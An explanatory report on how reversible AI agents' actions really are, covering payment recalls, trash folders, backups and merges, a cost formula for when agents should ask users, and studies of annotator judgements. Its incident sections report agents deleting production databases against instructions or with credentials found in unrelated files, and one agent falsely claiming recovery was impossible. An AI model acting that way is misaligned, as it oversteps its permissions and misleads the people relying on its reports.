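An agent's choice of payment method can leave the user without the option of a chargeback. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports the six banks' concern that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent might do this because the provider earns a higher commission, or just to save the user money. If a shop gives a 2% discount for paying by bank transfer, the agent saves $18 on the $900 camera. If the shop then fails to deliver, the user can't use a chargeback to recover the $882 they paid.

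Instant payments usually reach the recipient within seconds, which leaves almost no time to cancel them. A customer who spots a mistake can ask their bank for a *recall*, but this is generally only a request to return the money. The customer's bank contacts the recipient's bank, which normally needs the recipient's consent. In the euro area, banks can pass on such a request for up to 13 months after a payment, but the recipient can still refuse.

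A recall is most likely to succeed when the payment went to the wrong account and the money is still there. The recipient has no right to keep it, although the sender may have to sue if they refuse to return it. A shop that delivered the camera the agent ordered is entitled to the money. It may give a refund under its returns policy, but the recall request gives it no extra reason to.

US law on wire transfers makes the same distinction. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the sender can normally cancel it only with that bank's agreement. Even then, the payment must have been unauthorised, a duplicate, too large or sent to someone who wasn't entitled to it, so a payment to the right shop for the wrong camera doesn't qualify.

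As an exception, US consumers can generally cancel an international transfer within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the money hasn't been collected by the recipient or deposited in the recipient's account. An agent that checks the details immediately after paying might catch a mistake in time, but a user who first reads the confirmation that evening will be too late to cancel.

Fraud reimbursement schemes don't usually cover simple mistakes. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many customers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme doesn't cover payments sent to the wrong account by mistake, or disputes with a genuine shop about what it supplied. The rules are written for cases where a fraudster deceives a person, so it is less clear whether they apply when a fake shop deceives only the agent.

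Days before Muse's UK launch, an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA-supervised test using Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer. It paid directly from a bank account, with a spending limit but no card. According to Media Drum World, TrueLayer's Simoneschi said existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. But a direct bank payment normally carries neither section 75 protection nor a right to a chargeback, and the 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover fresh food, so a customer whose agent ordered the wrong pizzas would mostly depend on the restaurant's goodwill.

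Direct debits, in which the company collects the money from the customer's account, can be easier to reverse than card payments. Under the main euro direct debit scheme, a consumer can get an authorised payment back within eight weeks without giving a reason. If an agent signs the user up for the wrong gym, the user can recover the fee but still has to cancel the membership, because the gym can otherwise claim the money again.

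### Gift cards and cryptocurrency

A gift card loses its value once someone uses the code. If an agent emails a $100 gift card to the wrong person, the shop may be able to cancel it before the recipient spends it, but many shops don't promise to. The user probably can't get a chargeback, because the shop sent a working card to the address the agent gave.

Paying a reputable shop with a gift card is less risky, but a refund often comes as another gift card or store credit. ConsumerAffairs reports US Federal Trade Commission advice that it is a warning sign when a seller accepts only gift cards, wire transfers, cryptocurrency or payment apps. An agent that treats these payment methods as ordinary checkout options could send money to a scammer with little chance of recovering it.

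With cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, no bank or card network can reverse a confirmed payment. The sender can sometimes replace a Bitcoin payment before the network confirms it, but after that they need the recipient to send the money back. If the agent mistyped the address, the money may have gone to an address that no one controls. Some issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens usually tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze tokens in cases of theft or fraud, but they don't offer this as a way to undo an ordinary purchase.

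Even a willing recipient may not be able to undo the whole loss. Suppose an agent pays $900 in Bitcoin for the wrong camera and the shop agrees to refund the dollar price. If Bitcoin has risen by 10% since the purchase, the refund buys back only about 91% of the Bitcoin the user spent, before fees. Refunding the same amount of Bitcoin would avoid that loss, but the shop would have to return Bitcoin worth $990 for a camera it sold for $900.

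## Restoring deleted or overwritten data

Recovering a deleted file is usually easier than recovering a payment, because no shop or bank has to agree to return anything. The mail or file service often keeps deleted items in a trash folder for a limited time, during which the user can restore them without help. Some ways of deleting skip the trash folder. If an agent overwrites part of a document that still exists, the user needs the document's version history or a backup, because the trash folder holds only deleted items.

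### How a trash folder works

When someone deletes an email, the service normally marks the message as deleted, hides it from the inbox and shows it in the trash. Programmers call this a soft delete. Restoring the message removes the mark. The service later purges the trash, erasing every item that has been there longer than a set period.

According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days, after which users can't recover them. Google also keeps deleted Drive files for 30 days. Microsoft keeps deleted OneDrive files for different periods on personal and work accounts.

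| Service | Time in the trash | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 30 days | An organisation's administrator can restore most messages for another 25 days |
| Google Drive | 30 days | Google may be able to recover files for their owner for another 25 days |
| OneDrive, personal | 30 days | No further period for the user |
| OneDrive, work or school | 93 days, unless an administrator has changed it | Depends on the organisation's own backups |

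A user may take much longer to notice a deletion than a mistaken purchase, because a deletion doesn't produce a parcel or a charge on a statement. If an agent deletes some receipts while tidying a mailbox in March, the user may not notice until they fill in a tax return in January, after all the recovery periods in the table have ended.

### Deletions that skip or shorten the trash period

Anyone with access to a trash folder, including an agent, can usually empty it. Files in Google Drive's trash still count towards the user's storage limit, so an agent told to free up space won't free any by moving files there. Emptying the trash would free the space, but it would also erase everything else the user had deleted in the past month.

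When a OneDrive recycle bin is full, Microsoft automatically deletes the oldest items after three days. An agent that deletes thousands of photos could fill the bin and leave the user less time to restore files they deleted earlier.

The effect of removing a shared Google Drive file depends on who owns it. If the owner moves the file to the trash, other people can still open it until Google deletes it permanently, so they may not realise they are about to lose it. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* suggests making someone else the owner before the file is permanently deleted. If the user doesn't own the file, removing it only takes it out of their own Drive, and everyone else keeps it. An agent therefore needs to check who owns a file before it can tell what "Remove" will do.

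An agent may also delete things in ways that bypass the trash. The programming interfaces for Gmail and Drive can delete an item immediately as well as move it to the trash. On a Mac or Linux computer, the command `rm`, which coding agents use often, deletes a file without moving it to the trash. The help pages for the ordinary website don't describe either method.

A synchronised copy on another device offers little protection. Google says that with Google Drive for desktop, a file that goes into the trash in one place goes into the trash everywhere.

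### What a restored item may lack

A file restored from OneDrive's recycle bin returns to its original folder. Other kinds of recovery restore less. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, the restore process for administrators doesn't recover drafts, spam, deleted labels or how labels were nested. Gmail users sort mail with labels instead of folders, so if an agent deletes 4,000 client emails and their labels, an administrator may be able to recover the emails, but someone will have to sort them again.

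Sometimes the only surviving copy is on a laptop or attached to an old email. The user can upload it to the file service, but it becomes a new file with a new link. People who had access to the original don't automatically get access to the new file, and the original's comments and version history are gone. Links in other people's documents still lead to the deleted file.

Restoring an item also doesn't undo the effects of its absence. An unread invitation can be restored intact from the trash three days after the event. If an agent deletes a registration form and the user restores it a week later, it won't have responses from people who tried to register that week. Some of them may try again, but the user probably doesn't know who they were.

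### Version history and backups

Version history keeps earlier states of a document as people edit it. If an agent rewrites a report badly, the user can restore yesterday's version. A backup is a separate copy, usually made at regular intervals, and can cover a whole account or database.

A backup can't contain work done after it was made. If a company backs up its data at 2 a.m. each night and an agent erases everything at 11 p.m., the latest copy is 21 hours old. If accidents are equally likely at any hour, restoring from a nightly backup loses an average of 12 hours of work. The company may also have to stop work while it restores the data.

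Restoring more than the damaged items can also undo good work. Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive* says Microsoft 365 subscribers can restore their entire OneDrive if something goes wrong. This is useful after an agent has damaged hundreds of files, but returning the whole account to an earlier date also reverses the user's own edits since then.

An app's code and its data often need to be restored separately. On Replit, a service for building apps with an AI agent, restoring the database doesn't roll back the code, or vice versa. If an agent has changed both, restoring only one may leave the code relying on data that the database no longer has. Replit keeps 7 days of history for a live database on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans, according to its *Data recovery*. An agent told to cut costs could therefore move a customer from Pro to Core and shorten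 the time left to undo mistakes it has already made.

### Restoring a file that someone else has changed

Restoring a saved copy of a shared file can erase a colleague's later edits. A *three-way merge* can keep those edits because it removes only the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi also tested restoring the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
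|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Colleague's edit erased, 4 of 4 | Colleague's edit erased, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if unchanged | Original restored, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and colleague's kept, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |

The four cases were short artificial texts that differed in their characters and line endings, so they are much weaker evidence than four different documents would be. The paper is also a preprint. Still, the result in the first row doesn't depend much on the sample, because replacing a whole file necessarily removes whatever people have added to it.

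A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit by comparing the file before the edit, the file just after it, and the current file. Suppose the agent changes two paragraphs of an event notice and a colleague then changes two.

| Paragraph | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €40 | €45 | €45 | €40 |
| Venue | Leeds | Leeds | York | York |
| Date | 3 May | 4 May | 5 May | A person has to decide |

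The price still matches the agent's version, so the merge restores the original price. The agent never changed the venue, so the merge keeps the colleague's correction. The agent and the colleague both changed the date, and the three versions don't show whether the colleague would still want 5 May without the agent's edit.

A merge can also finish without a conflict and produce a wrong document. If the colleague had added a paragraph saying that the €45 includes lunch, the merge would restore the €40 price but leave that paragraph unchanged. Someone should read a merged document before sending it.

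### Shared code, databases and unsaved text

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git. A common way to undo a commit removes the latest one, whoever made it. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the undo removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk but no longer in the project's history. Checking first that the latest commit was the agent's prevented this.

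In one database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so comparing it with a record of that state would have suggested a perfect recovery.

Changing a value back was safer when the command included a condition, such as setting a price back to €40 only if it is still €45. In the tests, this kind of undo restored the old value and preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, it did nothing. Each result came from two small artificial databases.

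In the closed-tab tests described earlier, recovery depended on the browser, the type of editor and whether the page itself saved the text. When a plain form saved a copy after every keystroke, its full text came back in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. If a form had saved only the first edit, only that edit came back when the researchers opened the page afresh.

Restarting Chromium or Firefox erased any text that the page hadn't saved to persistent storage. If the browser restarted with a new profile, even the saved copy was unavailable. This could easily affect agents, because many run in temporary profiles that their operators discard after each task.

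The writers in all these experiments took turns, so the results don't cover cases where people edit a file while someone is restoring it. The results also don't show how often recovery works in ordinary use.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. The agent then ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence of the cause because the agent only generated the explanation afterwards.

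When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 18 July, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the agent was wrong and that "the rollback did work".

The Stack quotes Replit's introductory guide, which already told users that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent had therefore given a confident but wrong answer about a feature it couldn't look up.

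Published accounts disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credited Replit. This matters to other users because a rollback they can run themselves is more dependable than one that needs Replit's staff.

Lemkin still lost around 100 hours of work, according to heise, although it also describes the app as a demo. A Replit rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, so it can remove good work as well as the mistake. Replit's chief executive promised a refund, and the company began separating test and live databases and gave the agent access to the documentation.

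If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand while a usable copy still existed. Services delete old copies on a schedule, so a user who wrongly gives up can lose data that was still recoverable. When an agent reports that data is unrecoverable, the user should check the service's documentation and ask its support staff before rebuilding it.

### Two deletions in 2026 that affected the backups

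PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026, an agent working on its test system ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and that the deletion took nine seconds. He wrote the post before he knew whether he would get the data back.

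Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume on its website. The agent used Railway's API instead, which deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it, as Railway's Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who had tested the undo on the website would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletion could be reversed.

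The backups seemed to have gone as well. Crane found that the most recent one he could use was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups.

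By then the delay had caused further damage. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, a payment company, but no longer had accounts in the restored database. When the full data came back, anything entered in the meantime would have had to be merged with it.

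Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through its API as to those on its website. Crane's agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so the new undo window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. That is long enough for a company whose customers call on Saturday morning, but a company that is closed all weekend might not notice the deletion in time.

Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his online course platform in a different way, which he described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a stored list of what exists. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but it loaded an old list that included the live platform and told Terraform to destroy everything on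 the list.

Grigorev had relied on automatic nightly snapshots, but the same command deleted them too. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Upgrading his support plan to get a quick reply added about 10% to his cloud bill. He wrote that AWS had restored everything, but if the snapshot was from 2 a.m. that day, it couldn't have included homework students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

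He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. This is stronger evidence that the data can be restored than a list of backups on a screen, which is all he had before. In both cases, the company hosting the data had a copy that the customer couldn't see, but an agent can't count on that when deciding whether to delete something.

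### Checking whether the trash will help

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder called "Old contracts" from a user's Google Drive. It first has to find out whether the command it will use moves the folder to the trash or erases it. If the documentation is unclear, the agent can quickly check by creating an empty file, deleting it with the same command and looking for it in the trash.

The agent should then find out who owns the folder and who else uses it. If the user owns it, colleagues will lose access when Google purges the trash. The agent also needs to know whether the user could restore the folder without help or would need an administrator, who might be away or refuse.

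The purge date is easy to calculate, but it has to be later than the date when somebody is likely to notice that the contracts are missing. The files could also be purged early if the agent empties the trash later in the same task, or if the service has a rule for clearing full bins, as OneDrive does. If recovery depends on a backup, somebody should have restored something from it recently, and the agent's command must not be able to delete the backup.

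A colleague who opens the folder every week will probably notice that the contracts are missing within the 30 days before Google erases them. But if the company needs them only for an audit next spring, they will have been erased months before anyone looks.

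## Estimating what a mistake costs after it is undone

An undo feature such as a trash folder helps only if people notice the mistake in time. To decide whether an agent should ask before acting, someone has to estimate how likely the action is to be wrong, how likely people are to notice in time, and what they would lose if they did or didn't. Rough estimates are often enough, because the harm from a mistake tends to be many times larger or smaller than the trouble of asking.

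### The calculation

The agent first identifies how the action can be undone, who can undo it and by when. For a €120 jacket from an EU shop, the user has the right to withdraw from the purchase for 14 days after delivery. The agent then estimates the chance that someone will notice a mistake and undo it in time. It adds up what the user and everyone else would still lose if the mistake were undone, and what they would lose if it weren't. Finally, it compares the result with the burden of asking.

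Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, and *d* the chance that someone notices a wrong action and undoes it in time. Let *r* be the remaining cost after the undo, and *L* the loss if nobody ever undoes the action. The expected loss, which is the average over many similar actions, is then:

expected loss = *q* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Asking prevents only part of this loss, since users approve some mistaken requests without reading them properly. If *a* is the chance that asking catches an error and *c* is the burden of the interruption, the agent should ask when *a* × expected loss is greater than *c*.

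This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much a question would improve their next decision and ask only if that improvement exceeded the cost of asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. The researchers set the costs and rewards themselves, so the tests don't show that a model can work out what a wrong order would cost a real user. Their method scores an action by how well it fits what the user wanted. For an action with an undo, the score for a wrong choice could be based on the bracketed part of the formula.

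Considering only nominal reversibility amounts to setting *d* to 1 and *r* to 0 whenever an undo exists. The expected loss is then zero, however likely or harmful the mistake. An agent that worked this way would never ask before taking an action that has an undo.

### Three examples

The figures in these examples are illustrative. At €15 an hour for the user's time, a question costs €0.08, or about 20 seconds.

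An agent orders the wrong jacket one time in 20. Returning it costs €15 in postage and extra delivery charges, plus €5 for the 20 minutes the user spends packing and posting it. If the user misses the return deadline, they sell the €120 jacket for €48 and lose €72.

The same agent sends email with a 10-second delay while the user is busy elsewhere. One email in 100 goes to the wrong client. The user happens to see and cancel one in 50 of these misdirected emails, and cancelling costs nothing. Each of the others does €500 of damage.

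The agent also archives email, which moves a message out of the inbox but keeps it searchable. It archives the wrong message one time in 20. There is no deadline, and the user usually finds the message in a few seconds. When they don't, they spend eight minutes looking for it and asking the sender for another copy.

| | Jacket | Email | Archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
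| Chance of undoing it in time (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Remaining cost (*r*) | €20 | €0 | €0.05 |
| Loss if never undone (*L*) | €72 | €500 | €2 |
| Expected loss | €1.52 | €4.90 | about €0.01 |
| Loss that asking prevents (*a* = 0.7) | €1.06 | €3.43 | less than €0.01 |
| Ask, if a question costs €0.08? | Yes | Yes | No |

For the jacket, the expected loss is 0.05 × (0.8 × €20 + 0.2 × €72) = €1.52. The email has the better undo, since cancelling it restores everything at no cost, but its expected loss is three times as high because nobody is there to cancel it.

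None of these answers depends on precise figures. The agent should ask before ordering the jacket unless asking is 13 times as burdensome as estimated. It should archive without asking unless asking would prevent about nine times as much loss as estimated.

### When the chance of noticing changes the answer

Rearranging the formula gives the value of *d* below which the agent should ask:

[*L* − *c* / (*a* × *q*)] / (*L* − *r*)

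For the €500 email, this figure is about 0.98, so the agent could send it without asking only if the user would catch and cancel nearly every wrong one within ten seconds. A routine scheduling email might do only €20 of damage if it went to the wrong person, which lowers the figure to 0.43. With the same scheduling email and the same delay, the agent needn't ask if the user is at their desk and would catch half of such mistakes, but it should ask if they are in a meeting and would catch one in 50.

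The result for the jacket is above 1, so the agent should ask even if the user would certainly notice the mistake and return the jacket. The remaining €20 is enough to justify the question. This would still be true if postage and delivery were free, because a 1-in-20 chance of avoiding €5 of packing and posting is worth more than 8 cents.

Archiving gives a negative result, so asking isn't worthwhile even if nobody ever finds the message. That depends on the message, though. If it is a bill with a €30 late fee, the agent should ask when the user has a 90% chance of finding it in time, but not when the chance is 95%.

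### Why people miss mistakes that an agent makes

Designers built short undo windows for someone who has just pressed the button and is still looking at the screen. When an agent presses it and the user only reads a summary hours later, *d* is close to zero whether the window is 10 seconds or 30.

Most agents have done little to bring the user back in time to step in. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that they very rarely stopped to ask whether their work so far was correct. The researchers note that, without reminders, users often miss the chance to intervene. People also do other things while an agent works. A participant interviewed by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background.

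Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern in shopping and email, although they differ from programming. A user will notice a wrong jacket on opening the box but may miss an email sent to the wrong client, because it looks like any other sent message.

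Some mistakes give no sign for weeks. A specialist in Zhang and colleagues' workshops had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and hadn't noticed straight away. The researchers also describe someone who turns off a garden watering system from a phone and, if the command fails, may find out only from the water bill.

Checking the agent's work carefully doesn't always help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant used it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a harder task, comparing the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, participants working with the agent got the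 wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. A redesigned display later helped another 12 people find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which some users might not count as an error. The researchers had told participants to check the results, so people would probably miss more in everyday use.

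None of this research measured how often people catch an agent's mistake before an undo window closes, so someone who needs a figure for *d* has to use their own records or judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the delay before anyone detects an error, and the effects and costs that remain after recovery. A company could review a year of its agent's mistakes and count the ones people noticed in time. This would tend to overestimate *d*, because the records leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet.

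Letting the agent estimate *d* from its own confidence is also risky. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the agent's uncertainty to estimate the chance that a user will correct a wrong answer. That is a sensible shortcut in a conversation, where the user has the answer in front of them, but the agent's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether someone will see an email it sent while they were asleep. The same model sets the chance of a correction to zero when the agent ends the conversation itself, which is closer to the email case.

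*d* depends on whether the user notices the mistake in time, can undo it, and thinks undoing it is worth the trouble. If 90% of users would notice the wrong jacket in time but a ninth of those would keep it to avoid the postage, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Adding up what remains

The remaining cost includes money, time, and the effects of any delay. It should also include what other people lose. The €20 for the jacket counts only the user's loss. If the shop spends €12 on handling the return, *r* rises to €32 and the expected loss rises from €1.52 to €2.00. The answer doesn't change here, but it can when a return is free for the buyer and expensive for a small seller.

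Sometimes the remaining cost depends on when the user notices the mistake. The $600 hotel booking described earlier is fully refundable until 16 March, half refundable until 8 April, and nonrefundable after that. Suppose the agent books the wrong hotel on 1 March, and the user has a 60% chance of cancelling by the first deadline, a 30% chance of cancelling between the first and second, and a 10% chance of missing both. The average loss is 0.6 × $0 + 0.3 × $300 + 0.1 × $600 = $150. If the agent makes this mistake one time in 20, the expected loss per booking is $7.50. An agent that relied only on the phrase "free cancellation" would estimate the loss as zero.

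### The cost of asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits the cost of a question into notifying the user, answering, and waiting for the answer. The €0.08 in the examples covers little more than reading and answering. The 48 people in the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues spent an average of 32 seconds per task checking, which comes to about €0.13 at €15 an hour.

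An interruption can also break someone's concentration. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. If a question takes up four minutes of useful work, *c* is €1, and asking about the jacket is barely worthwhile.

Waiting for the user's answer can also lose money. If a sale ends at midnight and the user is asleep, an agent that waits could lose a €20 discount. Asking earlier helps because the agent can do other parts of the task while it waits. Wang and colleagues found that an agent can have reason to ask sooner when it has more of this independent work to do.

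One person may also have several agents asking questions, so a question from one delays the answers to the rest. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule can always find the best order by ranking each agent's question separately. So *c* depends on what else is waiting for the user, and 8 cents may be far too low for the fiftieth question of the day.

A well-timed question can also save time. Zhou and colleagues compared checks during a task with a single check at the end, using simulated agents that made mistakes. Checking during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, because people spent less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. It reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

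Agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how often they need to ask for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Many small actions

An action that is too small to ask about can still be expensive if the agent repeats it. If the agent archives 300 emails a week, the expected loss is about €3.70. Asking about each one would cost €24, but the agent could instead show the user a list once a week before archiving anything. If reading the list takes two minutes (€0.50) and catches half of the mistakes, it prevents about €1.80 of the loss.

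The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. Someone who judges each step separately might conclude that no step requires the agent to ask first, although the task as a whole clearly does.

Mistakes can also happen in batches. An agent that misreads an instruction to archive newsletters and archives every client message could hide 40 important emails in one morning. This may do much more than 40 times the harm of hiding one, since the user might miss a deadline and also miss the client's reminders. However, an inbox with no client mail is easier to notice than one missing message.

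### Harms that are hard to price

The harm done when an agent sends a private joke to someone's manager is hard to express in euros. Zhou and colleagues counted only time in their model, and they acknowledge that it leaves out emotional and social consequences, such as those of an email to the wrong person. Leaving a harm out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is nearly always wrong.

Often the user doesn't need to equate the harm to an exact amount of money. If the chances of making and catching a mistake are the same as in the email example, asking is worthwhile when the harm is worse than losing about €12. Most people can say whether they would rather lose €12 than have their manager read the joke, even if they couldn't put a figure on the embarrassment.

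This works less well for harm to other people. A user can decide how much embarrassment to risk, but can't reasonably accept a risk on behalf of a friend whose home address the agent might publish. An average also doesn't capture how bad a rare disaster would be. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €50,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of €5, but someone with €10,000 in savings would be right to treat the small chance of losing €50,000 as worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

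### The value of learning before committing

Economists have studied a similar choice about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how valuable it would be undeveloped. They showed that putting off an irreversible decision can be worthwhile if the decision-maker will learn something useful in the meantime, and they called the value of that learning *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

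The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that someone could clear for farming now or later. Suppose, using invented figures, that farming earns €60 million in each of two periods. If left standing, the forest is worth €20 million in the first period. In the second, it has a 40% chance of being worth €200 million, perhaps because of a rare plant, and a 60% chance of still being worth €20 million.

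| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | €60m + €60m = €120m |
| Decide now to keep it for good | €20m + 0.4 × €200m + 0.6 × €20m = €112m |
| Wait, learn its value, then decide | €20m + 0.4 × €200m + 0.6 × €60m = €136m |

Without the chance to learn, clearing the forest looks better than keeping it. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. The chance to learn adds €24 million to the value of keeping the forest for now, and makes waiting €16 million better than clearing at once. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses the term "quasi-option value" for the €24 million, while the OECD uses it for the €16 million. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) also separates the value of learning, given that the forest stays, from the net value of keeping it.

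An approval pause resembles the third choice, because it postpones the action while the agent finds out what the user wants. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. So asking a user to approve an email address achieves nothing if they can't tell whether it is right. Fisher and Hanemann add that information isn't worth buying for more than its expected value, which is also why the agent compares the benefit of asking with *c*.

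Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of an action, which people then weigh against its costs as usual, so some irreversible actions are still worth taking. By the same reasoning, an agent that buys the wrong bus ticket one time in 20 can buy a non-refundable €2 ticket without asking, since asking would cost slightly more than it saved.

The forest comparison has limits. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, but an agent that waits an hour usually learns nothing unless the user looks at its question. The model also treats development as completely irreversible, while the OECD acknowledges degrees of irreversibility, since a replanted forest can look much like the old one and still have a different ecology. The formula for agents includes this kind of remaining cost as *r*.

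Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea, and agree that this strengthens the case for some development. Similarly, a user often can't say whether a jacket will fit until they try it on, so asking them beforehand won't tell the agent. If returns are cheap, ordering the jacket may be the best way to find out.

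Waiting can also cause losses that nobody can undo. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where the damage may grow while governments wait for better science. An agent that waits until morning for approval to book the last seat on a flight may lose it to someone else.

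## How reliably people and models judge reversibility

Few people will estimate an expected loss for everything an agent might do. A simpler approach is to label each kind of action in advance as reversible, irreversible or something in between, and have the agent ask before taking any action past a chosen point on that scale. This works only if different people, or a person and a model, give the same action the same label.

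### Separating the undo from what it leaves

After their workshops, Zhang and colleagues replaced their single scale of reversibility with two questions: how someone would reverse an action, and what would remain afterward.

| Question | Possible answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Instantly reversible | Turning dark mode off again |
| | Several steps | Restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership |
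| | Several steps within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| | Depends on the stage | Cancelling an order before shipping, or returning it afterwards |
| | Irreversible without outside help | Asking customer service to restore a deleted account |
| Roll-back effects | Returns to the initial state | Undoing a formatting change |
| | Initial changes remain | Reverting a shared document, which keeps its editing history |
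| | Other side effects | Cancelling an order, which triggers a confirmation email |

The first question measures something close to nominal reversibility, and the second covers the effects that remain after an action is undone. But the second records only the type of effect, not its severity, so losing $300 on a cancelled hotel room and receiving an unwanted confirmation email could both count as side effects.

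To test the scheme, 15 people recorded 250 tasks in popular phone apps, looking for actions they wouldn't want an agent to take by itself. Sixteen trained annotators then labelled these recordings and 1,319 others from two existing collections. Two annotators labelled each recording, and a third settled any disagreement.

The first two annotators agreed on reversibility in 55.5% of cases and on roll-back effects in 90.5%. They also rated each action's overall impact as minimal if an agent could take it without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm it first, and significant if they would want to do it themselves. They agreed on this rating in 95.0% of cases.

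### How far easy cases explain the agreement

Annotators can agree very often simply because most cases have the same obvious answer. The two existing collections consisted mainly of browsing and searching, and about 85% of the completed recordings across all three sets were labeled "minimal impact". Two annotators who ignored the recordings and assigned labels at random in the overall proportions would have agreed about 73% of the time.

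The 95% agreement on overall impact is well above what chance would produce. If the figure covers only the team's own recordings, where the labels were more evenly spread, chance agreement would have been about 37%. So the high agreement isn't just a result of easy cases. Zhang and colleagues do mention, though, that annotators sometimes disagreed over whether an impact was moderate or significant.

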